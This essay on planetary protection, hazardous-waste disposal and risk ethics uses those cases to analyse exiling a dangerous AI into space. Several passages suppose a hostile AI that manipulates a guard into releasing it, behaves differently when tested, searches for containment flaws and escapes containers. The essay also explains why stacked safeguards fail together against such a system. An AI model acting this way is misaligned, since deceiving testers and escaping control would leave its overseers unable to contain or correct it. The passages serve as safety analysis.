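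Microbes that reach another planet can keep multiplying after 50 years. Sagan and colleagues calculated that a microbe dividing only once a month could, if nothing limited its growth, make microbes as numerous in Martian soil as in Earth's in under a decade. (A hundred doublings make about 10³⁰ microbes and take a little over eight years.) They offered this as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that contamination in year 51 would affect a planet about as much as contamination in year 49.

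The rules protect worlds with oceans under their ice for 1,000 years, counted from the start of this century. One study found that wreckage from a crash on Jupiter's moon Ganymede would take at least 7,000 years to sink to ice warm enough for Earth microbes to grow. COSPAR cites it as an example of the reasoning that can exempt a mission from the stricter categories. The microbes might all die on the way down, which would make the exemption harmless. But a mission can qualify without evidence that they would die, as long as they would reach the warmer ice after the 1,000 years end. Any remaining risk is then displaced to whoever or whatever is there thousands of years from now.

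### What changed in 2026

COSPAR published new rules for icy worlds in January 2026. They cover every round body whose outer layer is mostly water ice, whereas the old rules singled out Europa and Enceladus, moons of Jupiter and Saturn. Missions to all of these bodies now start in Category III or IV. To qualify for the less strict Category II, a team has to show a chance below 1 in 10,000 that any part of its spacecraft will reach somewhere warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. COSPAR based the test on temperature because some very salty water stays liquid in colder places, but no known Earth organism can reproduce there. It doubts that any team could meet the Category II requirement for Europa or Enceladus, which may have water near the surface.

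The changes to the Mars rules are more contentious. In late August NASA advertised for outside experts to join a team called M-FORCE, which would reassess the risk from orbiters and from landers that aren't looking for life. Cowing (2026) reproduces the call in *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*. The team was to use more than 60 years of data to estimate new ranges for the probability that microbes escape, survive and grow, and to finish by November.

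Isaacman's directive appeared on 29 September, before the team had reported. It immediately replaces detailed rules about spore counts with a NASA baseline of 1 in 10,000 per mission, but keeps the existing requirements for missions that search for life. Isaacman asked for recommendations by December covering every body NASA explores. He also wrote that NASA aims to "further reduce this threshold". Taken literally, that would make the limit stricter, which is odd in a directive meant to let NASA explore faster.

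COSPAR's panel met the same day and endorsed a similar change. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that Mars missions could either meet the present spore limits or show by calculation that the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 over the 50 years. COSPAR's Bureau must approve the change and had not announced a decision by early December. *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) reports that M-FORCE had met in Cleveland by late October and expected to give Isaacman its findings within weeks. Neither those findings nor the December recommendations seem to have been published yet.

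Probabilities are coming back 42 years after COSPAR demoted them, and there are reasonable arguments for using them. The National Academies noted in 1992 that estimates of the chance of microbes growing on Mars fell steadily as people learned more about the planet. A calculation can also account for the details of a mission, which a fixed spore count can't. Astronauts will make spore counts meaningless anyway, because they carry trillions of microbes and COSPAR accepts that they can't work entirely inside sealed systems.

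Cost is a weaker argument, at least for robotic missions. The European Space Agency puts planetary protection at up to about 5% of the cost of landing the Rosalind Franklin rover, and under 1% for the Trace Gas Orbiter (Blizovsky 2026, *לקראת משימות מאוישות*, in Hebrew).

Isaacman changed the baseline before asking for the assessment, and that order is harder to defend. Sagan and colleagues argued that when experts disagree about quarantine, "the burden of proof must fall on those advocating a relaxation of standards".

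### Whom the rules protect

COSPAR states two aims, to protect the scientific study of life's origins and to protect Earth, and neither covers protecting alien life for its own sake. The 1964 resolution, quoted in the National Academies' *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), called for keeping Mars clean until the search for life had been "satisfactorily carried out", because contamination might permanently ruin the search. NASA's 1967 policy was more explicit. It barred the agency from carrying Earth life to a planet until scientists had found out whether the planet had life of its own and had explored what that life was like. Read strictly, the policy would have allowed contamination after that, even if the planet had life.

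The details of the rules follow from their aims. A lander looking for life may carry up to 30 spores on its surfaces, while another kind of lander may carry up to 300,000. A stray microbe is equally dangerous to a Martian organism whichever lander it arrives on, but the stricter limit prevents a false alarm in which an instrument detects microbes brought from Earth. If scientists find something alive in a returned sample, the policy is to keep it sealed unless they sterilise it, which would kill it.

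Some of the rules protect native life, whatever their purpose. COSPAR applies the 30-spore limit to any lander that enters a "special region" of Mars, where Earth microbes might grow, even if the lander carries no instruments for finding life. Martian microbes would also be most likely to live in these regions. One can also argue that the search has to come first, because people can't protect organisms they haven't found.

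For the first 50 years, people who care about the science and people who care about Martian life want much the same thing, a clean spacecraft. They disagree about what should happen afterward. If Martian microbes matter for their own sake, the protection should get stronger once people find them, and it should not expire on a date fixed at launch. COSPAR says later rules for crewed missions should not be relaxed without scientific review, but it does not say what a discovery would require. Article IX could support either side because it does not specify who or what contamination has to harm.

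Sagan and colleagues also thought that dormant spores scattered across Mars could spoil it for people who might one day want to use it, even if nothing ever grew. They complained that nobody had tried to estimate what an uncontaminated Mars might be worth.

### Apollo 11 and the tardigrades

Sagan had warned in 1962 that astronauts might bring back deadly lunar organisms. Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless, but according to Prologue Magazine, no politician wanted to publicly accept even a remote risk of killing everyone on Earth. Congress paid for a Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, where NASA would isolate the crew, the spacecraft and the rocks.

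The quarantine was breached before anyone could isolate anything, because Apollo 11's capsule vented its air on the way down and the crew opened it in the Pacific. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer quoted in IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*, said that if the Moon had held organisms able to reproduce in the ocean, "we would have been toast". The historian Dagomar Degroot, whose study Scoles describes in *Cosmic luck*, found that the measures were more inadequate than most people had realised. He concluded that the protocol looked like a success "only because it was not needed".

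If the chance of dangerous Moon microbes was 1 in 1,000, a quarantine that did nothing would still have looked successful 99.9% of the time. A good result is therefore almost no evidence that a safeguard against a rare danger works. The same would apply to exile if the first exiled AI caused no trouble.

Some researchers now want to quarantine samples from other worlds in a laboratory on the Moon until scientists know whether they are dangerous, according to EarthSky. The proposal resembles the plan to study an alien AI there, but unlike a microbe, an AI could try to persuade a guard to release it, for example by offering a cure for his daughter. The samples would also have to be handled carefully under COSPAR's policy, which treats Earth and the Moon as one environment so that people can travel freely between them.

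The crash of the Israeli lander Beresheet on the Moon on 11 April 2019 is a cautionary example of forward contamination. The lander carried a tiny archive of human knowledge supplied by the Arch Mission Foundation. The archive also held thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that it probably survived the crash. The foundation's head, Nova Spivack, had not mentioned the tardigrades to SpaceIL, which ran the mission, or to the company that built the lander. In an interview quoted by The Space Review, he said they "just decided to take the risk" because "space agencies don't like last-minute changes."

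The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American launches, reviews payloads for planetary protection. Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here* notes that SpaceIL disclosed its hazardous materials and mission plans, but could not disclose animals it didn't know about. The tardigrades probably did no harm, and the regulator might have allowed them even if they had been declared, because the Moon is in Category II and has no limit on microbes. But the review depended on a list of what was on board, and one person made the decision for everyone by leaving the tardigrades off it.

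### Rules that states have to enforce

Private missions need a state's authorisation under Article VI, so a government could make COSPAR's policy binding on them. States have not done this, which Moro-Aguilar and Tennen call a significant gap. COSPAR itself can only recommend that operators share their plans before launch and report afterwards. The UK Space Agency's *Protecting our planet 1 year on* (2026) credits British lobbying for the clearer requirements for lunar missions in COSPAR's latest policy.

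People can also excuse breaking a voluntary rule by saying that someone else has already broken it. In 1967 a group of American scientists argued that the Soviet probe Zond 2 might have hit Mars unsterilised, and that the United States could therefore relax its own standards. Sagan and colleagues compared this to throwing lighted matches in a dry forest because someone else has just thrown one, even though the first match may go out. They suggested that sending the Soviet Union batteries that could withstand sterilisation would do more good than letting American probes carry microbes to Mars. An AI company whose rival had already exiled a system would be tempted to make the same excuse, and the same objection would apply unless the first AI had clearly done all the damage possible.

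### What a rule for exiled AI would need

Planetary protection rules would not stop anyone from exiling an AI. COSPAR's policy covers biological and organic contamination, so a sterile computer holding a hostile superintelligence could meet every requirement for landing on Europa. The policy has no category for destinations outside the solar system. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty is broader, because "harmful contamination" need not mean living things, and a government might argue that it includes machines that copy themselves.

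A rule written for dangerous AIs would have to protect the receiving parties for their own sake, not just the interests of scientists who hope to study them. It would need inspectors with the power to open payloads, because someone could smuggle an AI aboard on a portable drive as easily as Spivack smuggled the tardigrades. The inspectors would also have to look for copies left on Earth, which planetary protection doesn't require because microbes that remain here are not its concern. The rule should cap the total risk from all launches and divide that allowance between countries, as COSPAR once did for Mars.

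It also could not have an end date. At Voyager 1's speed, a spacecraft would take more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Under a 50-year or 1,000-year limit, the risk to anyone living there would count as zero.

Applying the calculation to an AI is a harder problem. A microbe reaches a warm, damp spot only if the wind happens to take it there, which is why that step could reduce the risk ten-thousandfold in the invented example. An AI would look for a suitable place and steer towards it. Sagan and colleagues worried that spacecraft might break open in ways that people "have not been clever enough to think of". A microbe could benefit from such an oversight only by luck, but an AI could search for one. Testing is also less reliable for an AI because, unlike spores, it may behave differently when it is being tested. And no one has an equivalent of the oven, a treatment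 known to make an AI ten thousand times less dangerous. A developer who had one would have little reason to send the AI away.

Suppose an exiled AI had to get past four barriers before it could harm anyone, and each had a 90% chance of stopping it. The microbial formula multiplies the four chances of failure, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, to get 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit, so the launch would pass. But multiplying is right only if an AI that gets past one barrier is no more likely to get past the next. If the 10% stands for the chance that the AI is clever enough, an AI that beats the first barrier will probably beat the others. In the worst case, where any AI that beats one barrier beats them all, the risk is 10%, a thousand times the limit.

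## Exporting, sinking, launching and burying hazardous waste

Planetary protection mostly concerns microbes that travel by accident, but people have put hazardous waste out of reach on purpose. They have exported it, sunk it at sea and studied launching it into space, and they are now starting to bury it permanently.

### The voyage of the Khian Sea

In 1986 Philadelphia had more incinerator ash than it could get rid of. Landfills in four other states had refused it, so the city's contractor, Joseph Paolino & Sons, hired a shipping company to take about 14,000 tons to a man-made island in the Bahamas. The Bahamian government refused permission before the ship, the Khian Sea, arrived. According to The Seattle Times' *Garbage ash that nobody wanted* (2000), port after port then turned the ship away, while the description of its cargo changed from "incinerator ash" to "general cargo" and then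 to "bulk construction material".

When the ship reached Haiti on December 31, 1987, the ash was being called "top soil fertilizer", and two brothers of a corrupt colonel had signed a contract to take it. The crew had put about 4,000 tons on a beach when the government ordered them to reload it, but they sailed away without it.

*United States of America, v. William P. Reilly* (1994), the Third Circuit's appeal ruling in the criminal case that followed, describes what happened to the rest of the ash. In May 1988 the ship left Delaware Bay against Coast Guard orders, and the crew dumped ash into the Atlantic for about two weeks, until their equipment broke down. The crew dumped the remaining ash in the Indian Ocean and reached Singapore that November with empty holds. A jury convicted two executives at the shipping company's American agent of lying under oath, and also convicted one of them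 of ocean dumping. The charges did not cover the ash on the beach.

That ash was probably less dangerous than its reputation suggested. Tests for Greenpeace found lead, cadmium and dioxin in it, but Philadelphia's environmental attorney cited milder results from American regulators, and even a Greenpeace campaigner agreed that the stigma far exceeded the toxicity.

Philadelphia denied any legal duty to retrieve the ash from Haiti. In the late 1990s a New York City commission discovered that a waste company seeking business in the city had links to Paolino, and told the company to deal with the ash first. The company agreed to pay two-thirds of the transport cost, and Philadelphia gave $50,000. Jackson (2002), in *Ash Returns to Pennsylvania*, reports that about 2,435 tons ended up in a Pennsylvania landfill, 16 years after the ship set out. Roughly a sixth of the cargo was returned because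 it was lying on a beach and a regulator with no connection to Haiti happened to have some leverage, but nobody could recover the ash in the oceans.

### Asking before sending

Governments adopted the Basel Convention in 1989, after several scandals of this kind. Its main rule is prior informed consent, which works like this:

1. The exporting state notifies the receiving state, and any state the waste will pass through, in writing. The notice has to explain how the shipment could affect health and the environment.
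2. The receiving state replies in writing. It can agree, agree with conditions, refuse or ask for more information.
3. The exporting state may not let the shipment leave until it has that consent and proof of a contract for handling the waste safely.
4. If the parties can't complete the shipment as agreed and find no other safe arrangement, the exporting state must make sure the waste comes back, normally within 90 days.

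Consent obtained by fraud does not count. Under these rules, calling ash "top soil fertilizer" would have made the Haitian shipment illegal traffic, and the exporting state would have had 30 days to get it taken back. (The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it, so the rules would not have bound Philadelphia's government even if they had existed.)

Even genuine consent isn't always enough. The exporting state must stop a shipment if it has reason to believe the receiver will mishandle the waste, and it can't pass its responsibility to the receiver. Since December 2019 an amendment has also barred a listed group of mostly rich countries from sending hazardous waste to countries outside the group, even if the receiving government agrees. Haiti shows why some governments wanted this ban. The colonel's brothers agreed to take the ash, but the children who played on the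 beach were from other families.

Prior informed consent would suit an AI that a company wanted to offload to another country. The receiving government would learn how the system had behaved in testing and could refuse to host it or send it back. Returning an AI would be less effective than returning ash, because someone could keep a copy.

The notification rule does not work for exile, because there is nobody to notify. The Basel Convention covers waste sent to places outside any state's jurisdiction, but only if at least two states are involved. It would not cover a country that launched its own AI from its own territory, even if lawyers agreed that an AI was waste. The convention does forbid its members to export hazardous waste for disposal south of 60 degrees south, an area that includes all of Antarctica and has no government to notify.

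### Sinking it in the sea

The Basel Convention leaves out radioactive waste that other international rules already cover. For decades, countries dropped some of their radioactive waste into the deep ocean, where the water would dilute whatever leaked.

The London Convention of 1972 at first banned sea disposal only for high-level waste, the most radioactive kind. From 1983 a voluntary moratorium covered low-level waste too. Sjoblom and Linsley write in *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* that much of the pressure for tighter limits came from smaller countries that did no dumping themselves. On 12 November 1993 the convention's members voted to ban the sea disposal of all radioactive waste, with 37 nations in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans*. Each member had 100 days to opt out. Russia accepted the ban only years later,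 at which point all 81 members had agreed to it, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

Dumping waste at sea saved a few countries money and spread the risk among everyone who fished or lived by the sea. The practice ended largely because those people's governments had votes, but anyone living around another star would have no vote on what leaves Earth.

The delegates also called for a scientific review of sea dumping within 25 years. Governments could lift the ban if it turned out to be too cautious, but they could not so easily have collected thousands of corroded drums from the sea floor if dumping had turned out to be worse than they thought.

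### Launching it into space

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission asked NASA whether it could send radioactive waste into space. NASA compared four destinations: an orbit around Earth, one around the Sun, a path out of the solar system, and the Sun.

The Sun is the hardest of the four to reach. A spacecraft leaving Earth shares Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second. It has to lose almost all of that speed to fall straight into the Sun, but needs to gain only about 12 kilometres per second to escape the solar system. The orbits are much easier to reach. Zimmerman, Thompson and Lubick considered high orbits between those of communications satellites and the Moon, and an orbit around the Sun at 90% of Earth's distance. They found that the planned Space Shuttle, with an extra stage to carry the waste onward, would cost about half as much as existing rockets.

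NASA noted that "disposal" was not quite the right word for some of these missions, because people could later retrieve the waste, especially from Earth orbit. Other planners suggested a store on the Moon that would have contained the waste without putting it beyond reach, perhaps with a small crew to look after it.

The obvious danger of launching waste is that the rocket might fail. The Shuttle flew 135 times and was lost once during launch, in 1986. Finland expects to dispose of 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel. If each flight carried ten tonnes (an invented figure, and probably a generous one), that would take 650 flights. At the Shuttle's rate of loss, about five would fail, and the chance of no failures would be under 1%.

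A failed launch need not release waste if the container survives. If containers held in 99 out of 100 accidents, the chance of any release over the 650 flights would fall to about 5%. But a stronger container weighs more and leaves less room for waste, so the same amount of waste would require more flights.

Another option was to launch only the substances that stay dangerous longest. If they made up 1% of the weight, seven flights would be enough, with a 5% chance that at least one failed. The *Waste-Mixes Study for space disposal*, which the US Energy Department supported in 1981 and 1982, set out to weigh the benefit to an underground repository against the extra treatment, storage and transport required. Workers would have to separate the waste chemically, and each step could go wrong. Much of the waste from weapons production was also too dilute for the methods of the time. The other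 99% would stay on Earth, so a repository would still be necessary.

For that reason, the later studies treated space disposal as a supplement to burial, not a replacement. The Energy Department reviewed the alternatives in 1980 and made its decision in 1981. Congress then passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which aimed to develop mined repositories. Makhijani (2020) writes in *Nuclear-Spent Fuel and High-Level Radioactive Waste Disposal* that later events frustrated that aim despite billions of dollars in spending.

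*Conceptual Design for High-Level Nuclear Waste Disposal in Outer Space* (Rossetti and Smith, 2025) proposes sending waste to Jupiter on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy for about £2,460 per kilogram. At that price, launching Finland's fuel would cost about £16 billion, which is no longer absurd for a nuclear project. The rockets would also have to be extremely reliable.

### Burying it, and whether to lock the door

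On 22 October 2026, Finland's government granted the world's first operating licence for a permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The site is on the island of Olkiluoto. Workers will seal the fuel in iron and copper canisters and place them in bedrock tunnels 400 to 450 metres deep, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Finnish law forbids importing other countries' nuclear waste for disposal.

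The repository is not in use yet. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the nuclear regulator still has to inspect it, and that Posiva, the company that built it, has given no starting date. Posiva plans to bury about 3,300 canisters, at up to 60 a year, until the 2120s. It will then fill in and close the tunnels. The state will become responsible for the fuel, and Posiva must preserve the records the state will need.

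Once the tunnels are full of clay and rock, the repository needs no one to look after it, and the canisters would stay where they were even if Finland's government collapsed in 2300. But if engineers discovered in 2200 that the copper was corroding faster than expected, they would have to dig back in, at great expense and some danger.

An open repository has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Engineers can inspect the canisters and remove them if something goes wrong or a better treatment is found. But later generations, who did not use the reactors' electricity, would have to pay for and carry out pumping, repairs and guarding. Thieves or floodwater could also get in through the tunnel the engineers use.

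France has tried to get some of both. Its 2016 law on deep repositories, in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d’une installation de stockage* (2016), defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and using a repository or to reconsider earlier choices. This includes being able to take waste back out. The law requires:

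- a pilot phase in which every package stays easy to retrieve and workers practise retrieving some
- a review of reversibility at least every five years
- a period of at least 100 years during which the disposal must remain reversible
- a new act of parliament before anyone can close the repository for good

Environmental groups challenged the law because it guarantees reversibility for only a century, while some of the waste will stay hazardous for up to 100,000 years, according to *What does France's nuclear waste plan in Bure mean for Luxembourg?* (Wantz, 2026). The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023) accepted part of their argument, holding that when lawmakers adopt measures that could seriously and lastingly harm the environment, they must preserve later generations' freedom of choice. But it accepted parliament's aim of not leaving the whole burden of the waste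 to those generations, and upheld the law.

I think the groups were right that 100 years is short but wrong to treat it as the main protection.

The requirement for a new act of parliament matters more, because it leaves the decision to close the repository to people who can draw on at least a century of experience with it. A design fault is also most likely to be found in the early decades, while the staff and records that could help fix it still exist.

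France has not yet built its repository, Cigéo. A public inquiry approved the plan in September 2026 but asked for stronger parliamentary control over the reversibility reviews, according to Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026). The government still has to authorise construction. If it does, Cigéo would start taking waste in 2050 and would hold about 83,000 cubic metres of it 500 metres underground. The official cost estimate is €33.36 billion.

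### Warning people who have forgotten

A closed repository stays safe without upkeep, but someone could still drill into it by accident. The United States has worked on this problem for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which buries waste from nuclear weapons work in a thick layer of salt. Federal rules require planners to consider the next 10,000 years, about twice as long as writing has existed, but allow them to count on guards for no more than the first 100 years after closure.

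In the early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories asked two teams of experts to design markers that could last that long. One member was Frank Drake, who had helped send the Arecibo message, which was also written for readers he knew almost nothing about. One proposal was a field of huge stone spikes, meant to look threatening to people who couldn't read the warnings. The later official design is plainer, with a large earth bank, granite monuments and buried rooms carrying messages in seven languages, including Navajo. Nobody has built it, because the plant is still taking waste.

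It is hard to know whether markers would help. A threatening monument might keep drillers away, or it might persuade treasure hunters that the site held something valuable. Some Egyptian tombs carried warnings and were robbed anyway. Leaving the site unmarked would avoid attracting the curious, but it would not stop a company from drilling for oil, which is a real possibility in that part of New Mexico.

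Hazardous waste at least stays next to its warning markers, but nobody could put a marker beside an AI that moves.

### A test for disposal that nobody can undo

These cases suggest asking, before disposing of something irreversibly, what people could later learn that would change the decision, what they could still do about it, and what the drawbacks of waiting are.

Suppose there is a chance *q* that people will find a better solution during the wait, and a chance *a* that they will still be able to use it. Let *s* be the harm that the better solution would avoid, and *c* the expected harm and expense of keeping the hazard within reach until then. Waiting is the better choice if

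*q* × *a* × *s* > *c*

| Irreversible step | What later people could learn | What they could still do afterwards | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping waste at sea | How fast the drums leak and where the leaks go | Very little | Storage on land |
| Launching waste out of the solar system | Better ways to treat it | Nothing | Storage on land |
| Closing a repository | Faults in the site, and better treatments | Dig it up, at great cost | Guards, repairs and an open tunnel |
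| Exiling an AI that is switched off | How to correct it, or prove that every copy is gone | Nothing | Guarding the weights |
| Exiling an AI that is running and trying to escape | The same | Nothing | A risk of catastrophe that may grow each year |

For waste, waiting becomes less risky in one respect, because the material decays. Caesium-137, a common product of nuclear fission, has a half-life of 30 years, so about 90% of it is gone after a century. Storage therefore deals with caesium-137 quite well, but it hardly affects plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years and loses only 0.3% in a century. Meanwhile *a* tends to fall, since no institution can be sure of lasting for centuries. At some point it makes sense to close the repository, even if people might still learn something by keeping it open.

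A switched-off AI neither decays nor improves, because its weights stay the same. Meanwhile, researchers learn more about how to examine and correct systems like it. The main risk of waiting is that someone steals it or turns it on. A running AI may get better at escaping as it learns, so waiting can become more dangerous each year. Exiling a running AI would not stop it from learning, so people could not safely forget it as they can buried waste.

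In the invented example, launching the AI left a total expected harm of 11 units if someone lived at the destination and 3 if nobody did. Suppose the company could instead hold the AI for ten years, then launch it if nothing better turned up. If researchers had a 30% chance of finding a way to make the AI harmless, and the company had a 90% chance of still being able to use that method, waiting would prevent about 3 units of expected harm with an inhabited destination (0.3 × 0.9 × 11). Waiting would therefore be better if the chance of an escape causing 100 units of harm during those ten years was below about 3%. With an empty destination, waiting would prevent only 0.8 units, so the chance of escape would have to be below 0.8%. A model stored on disconnected drives might well meet either limit. A running system that had already broken out of one container probably would not, and the first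 thing to try with that system is switching it off.

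## What is owed to those who cannot be asked

Haiti could have refused Philadelphia's incinerator ash if the shippers had described it honestly. The consent rules that governments later wrote for hazardous waste assume that the receiver can agree or refuse, but an exiled AI may never have a receiver who can. When may people impose a risk on others who have not agreed to it?

The philosopher Kelly Smith wants something like humanity's informed consent before anyone messages other stars. Smith argues in *METI or REGRETTI* (2020) that the central question is whether the people exposed to a risk agree to it, not how large it is. Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) starts by sorting people into those who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. When a company exiles an AI, the company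 decides and benefits. Most other people on Earth also benefit but have little say. Anyone living at the destination is exposed to the risk without benefiting or deciding.

### Three reasons nobody can ask them

Some of the people at risk do not exist yet, such as settlers who will be born on other planets in 2300. A vote of everyone alive today would leave them out. At least we know roughly what they would want, because they will be human.

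Others may exist but be too far away to consult. If astronomers found a civilisation 300 light years away, asking its permission and hearing the answer would take 600 years. An AI launched the day the answer came would need another 300 years to get there, so it would arrive about 600 years after the people there had agreed to it.

In most cases, though, nobody knows whether anyone is there, and estimates of the likelihood differ enormously. We know even less about what such beings would want. Wilson (2019), in *Should We Call E.T.?*, argues that conventional ethical theories are too centred on humans to apply easily to unknown aliens, whose needs may be nothing like ours. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a message will help its receivers. It matters less for exiling an AI, because we can object to sending strangers a hostile superintelligence while assuming only that they would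 rather not be destroyed.

### Adding up the harm

The simplest answer is that a launch is acceptable if it lowers total expected harm. To compare this with other answers, consider a version of the invented example in which every disaster kills everyone on a planet. If the AI stays, each person on Earth has a 10% chance of being killed. If the company launches it, that chance, including the dangers of the launch, falls to 3%. But for people on another planet with the same population, the chance of being killed rises from zero to 8%.

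If 100 units stand for the deaths of everyone on Earth, the total rises from 10 to 11, so the launch is wrong. If the chance on the other planet were 6%, the total would fall to 9 and the launch would be right.

This treats a risk to strangers as if it were a risk to oneself. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* describes this as a general problem with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. Utilitarianism always allows a large enough advantage to one person to justify a disadvantage to another. It makes no moral distinction between accepting a danger for one's own benefit and imposing the same danger on someone else. In the second case, Earth would gain 7 units of safety and the other planet would lose 6. Its inhabitants might reasonably ask why they should bear that loss for Earth's benefit.

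### A right not to be put at risk

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but almost everyone is better off for having roads. Exiling a dangerous AI fails this test because the people at the destination belong to no such system and gain nothing from ours.

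A right against risk with no exceptions would forbid nearly everything. Even making toast imposes some risk on other people, as Martin Smith (2024) points out. The philosopher Robert Nozick considered banning all risky acts, or allowing them and compensating anyone whose rights they violated, but neither option is entirely satisfactory, according to Stockholm University. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the right would need a threshold, so that it ruled out only the larger risks. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines both thresholds and compensation as ways to permit everyday activities.

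Neither does much to justify exile. An 8% chance of being killed is well above the risk people would accept from a neighbour's household appliances. And if the AI destroyed a civilisation, nobody would be left to compensate, even if the senders found out.

It is less clear how much risk the company imposes when the destination is probably empty. If there is a one in a million chance that anyone lives there, the risk could be counted as 8% or as 8 in 100 million. Thomson held that the actual facts decide whether an act was permissible, even if people learn them only afterwards. The launch would then be wrong if someone turned out to be there, and the company might never know. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, whose book Jotwell reviews, prefers to judge risks by the evidence available to a reasonable person, who has a duty to look into the relevant facts before acting. Under this standard,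 which the company can apply before the launch, it should search the sky along the planned route and choose the emptiest direction it can find.

Rights can also give way when the alternative is much worse. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most philosophers think diverting it is permissible. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), such a "lesser-evil" justification requires the good achieved to substantially outweigh the harm, because the person on the side track still has a right not to be killed. Protecting Earth from 7 units of harm would therefore not justify imposing 6 on someone else, though it might justify imposing 1.

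### What each person could reject

Under T.M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act must be justifiable to each person separately. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that an act is wrong on this view if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only to what a principle does to them personally, so a million small complaints don't add up to a large one. They also can't reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would place a much greater burden on someone else.

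Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's complaints. *Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out, while *ex post* contractualists compare what happens to them in the end. Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

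Before the outcome is known, every child has reason to prefer the second vaccine. But if it is used, about 1,000 children will die, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. The ex post view therefore seems to require the first vaccine, which most people would think is the wrong choice.

The ex ante view also has a problem. Suppose a rule required doctors to perform painful and dangerous experiments on a few randomly chosen people against their will. Before anyone was chosen, the rule might be in everyone's interest, because the medical advances would probably help them and the doctors would probably choose someone else. Frick replies that each step has to be justifiable to everyone at the time it is taken, and nobody could justify the experiment to a person forced to undergo it.

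Exile benefits one group and puts the risk on another, so the senders can't defend it by saying that everyone faces the same gamble. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that cases with unequal risks can't be broken down into identical individual gambles, the way Frick breaks down the vaccine case. A contractualist has to compare the two groups directly. In the example, the launch lowers each Earth dweller's risk of being killed by 7 percentage points and raises each stranger's by 8. The strangers have the stronger complaint, so they could reject the launch.

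They could do so even if there were only 1,000 of them. On average, the launch would save 560 million of Earth's eight billion people and kill 80 of the strangers, but no one on Earth stands to gain as much as each stranger stands to lose. Some people will welcome this as protection for small groups, and others will find it absurd.

The opposite problem arises if the AI could reach many planets. Suppose it passed ten planets, each as populous as Earth, and everyone on them had a 2% chance of being killed. Each of these people would have a weaker complaint than someone on Earth, so the ex ante view would allow the launch, even though the total would rise from 10 to 23.

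Frick noticed a similar problem in his own theory. In his example, a miner called Gareth is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead reduce the other miners' chance of dying in a future accident from 3% to 1%. Reducing that risk would save two lives on average if there were 100 other miners, and 20,000 if there were a million. In both cases, Gareth's complaint is stronger than any other single miner's, so on the ex ante view, he should be rescued. Frick concludes that contractualism covers only part of morality, and that other people's welfare also counts.

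Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, an ex post contractualist, imagines 100 labourers about to work in a field with one buried mine, which is certain to injure one of them. The only person who can remove it would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being hurt, so beforehand none of them has as strong a complaint as the person who would remove the mine. But somebody will certainly be hurt, and Reibetanz Moreau argues that not knowing who is no reason to discount that person's complaint. If an AI had an independent 1% chance of destroying each of 500 inhabited planets, it would be 99.3% likely to destroy at least one, and on her view its makers could not excuse themselves by saying that they didn't know which.

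If the worst complaints on both sides are equally bad, Scanlon favours the principle that fewer people could object to so strongly. The number of people with such complaints then matters again, which would count against sending the AI past ten planets. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* also argues for the ex post view, claiming that the ex ante view has implications few contractualists could accept. But Scanlon has more recently endorsed the ex ante view.

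Suikkanen tries to combine the two by letting people object both to the harm they suffer and to having lived under a risk. If someone plays Russian roulette on another person and the gun doesn't fire, the target still has a complaint. By the same reasoning, a civilisation would have one even if an exiled AI passed by without harming it. But Suikkanen doesn't say how much weight the complaint about risk should get, and he shows that some version of his theory will match almost any view of cases like these. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but it also leaves the theory unable to settle whether a launch is right.

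### What a representative would accept

Doctors operate on an unconscious patient because the operation is for the patient's benefit and the patient would presumably agree. Someone appointed to represent the people put at risk by the launch would have no such reason to agree, because the launch is for someone else's benefit. A representative who cared only about the people at risk would refuse it even if the risk were 1%.

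The exception is an AI that was likely to break out and spread anyway. A controlled launch might then make its victims safer too, for example because the AI had agreed to avoid inhabited planets and would probably keep its word. If the launch lowered a distant planet's risk from 8% to 4%, that planet's representative should accept it.

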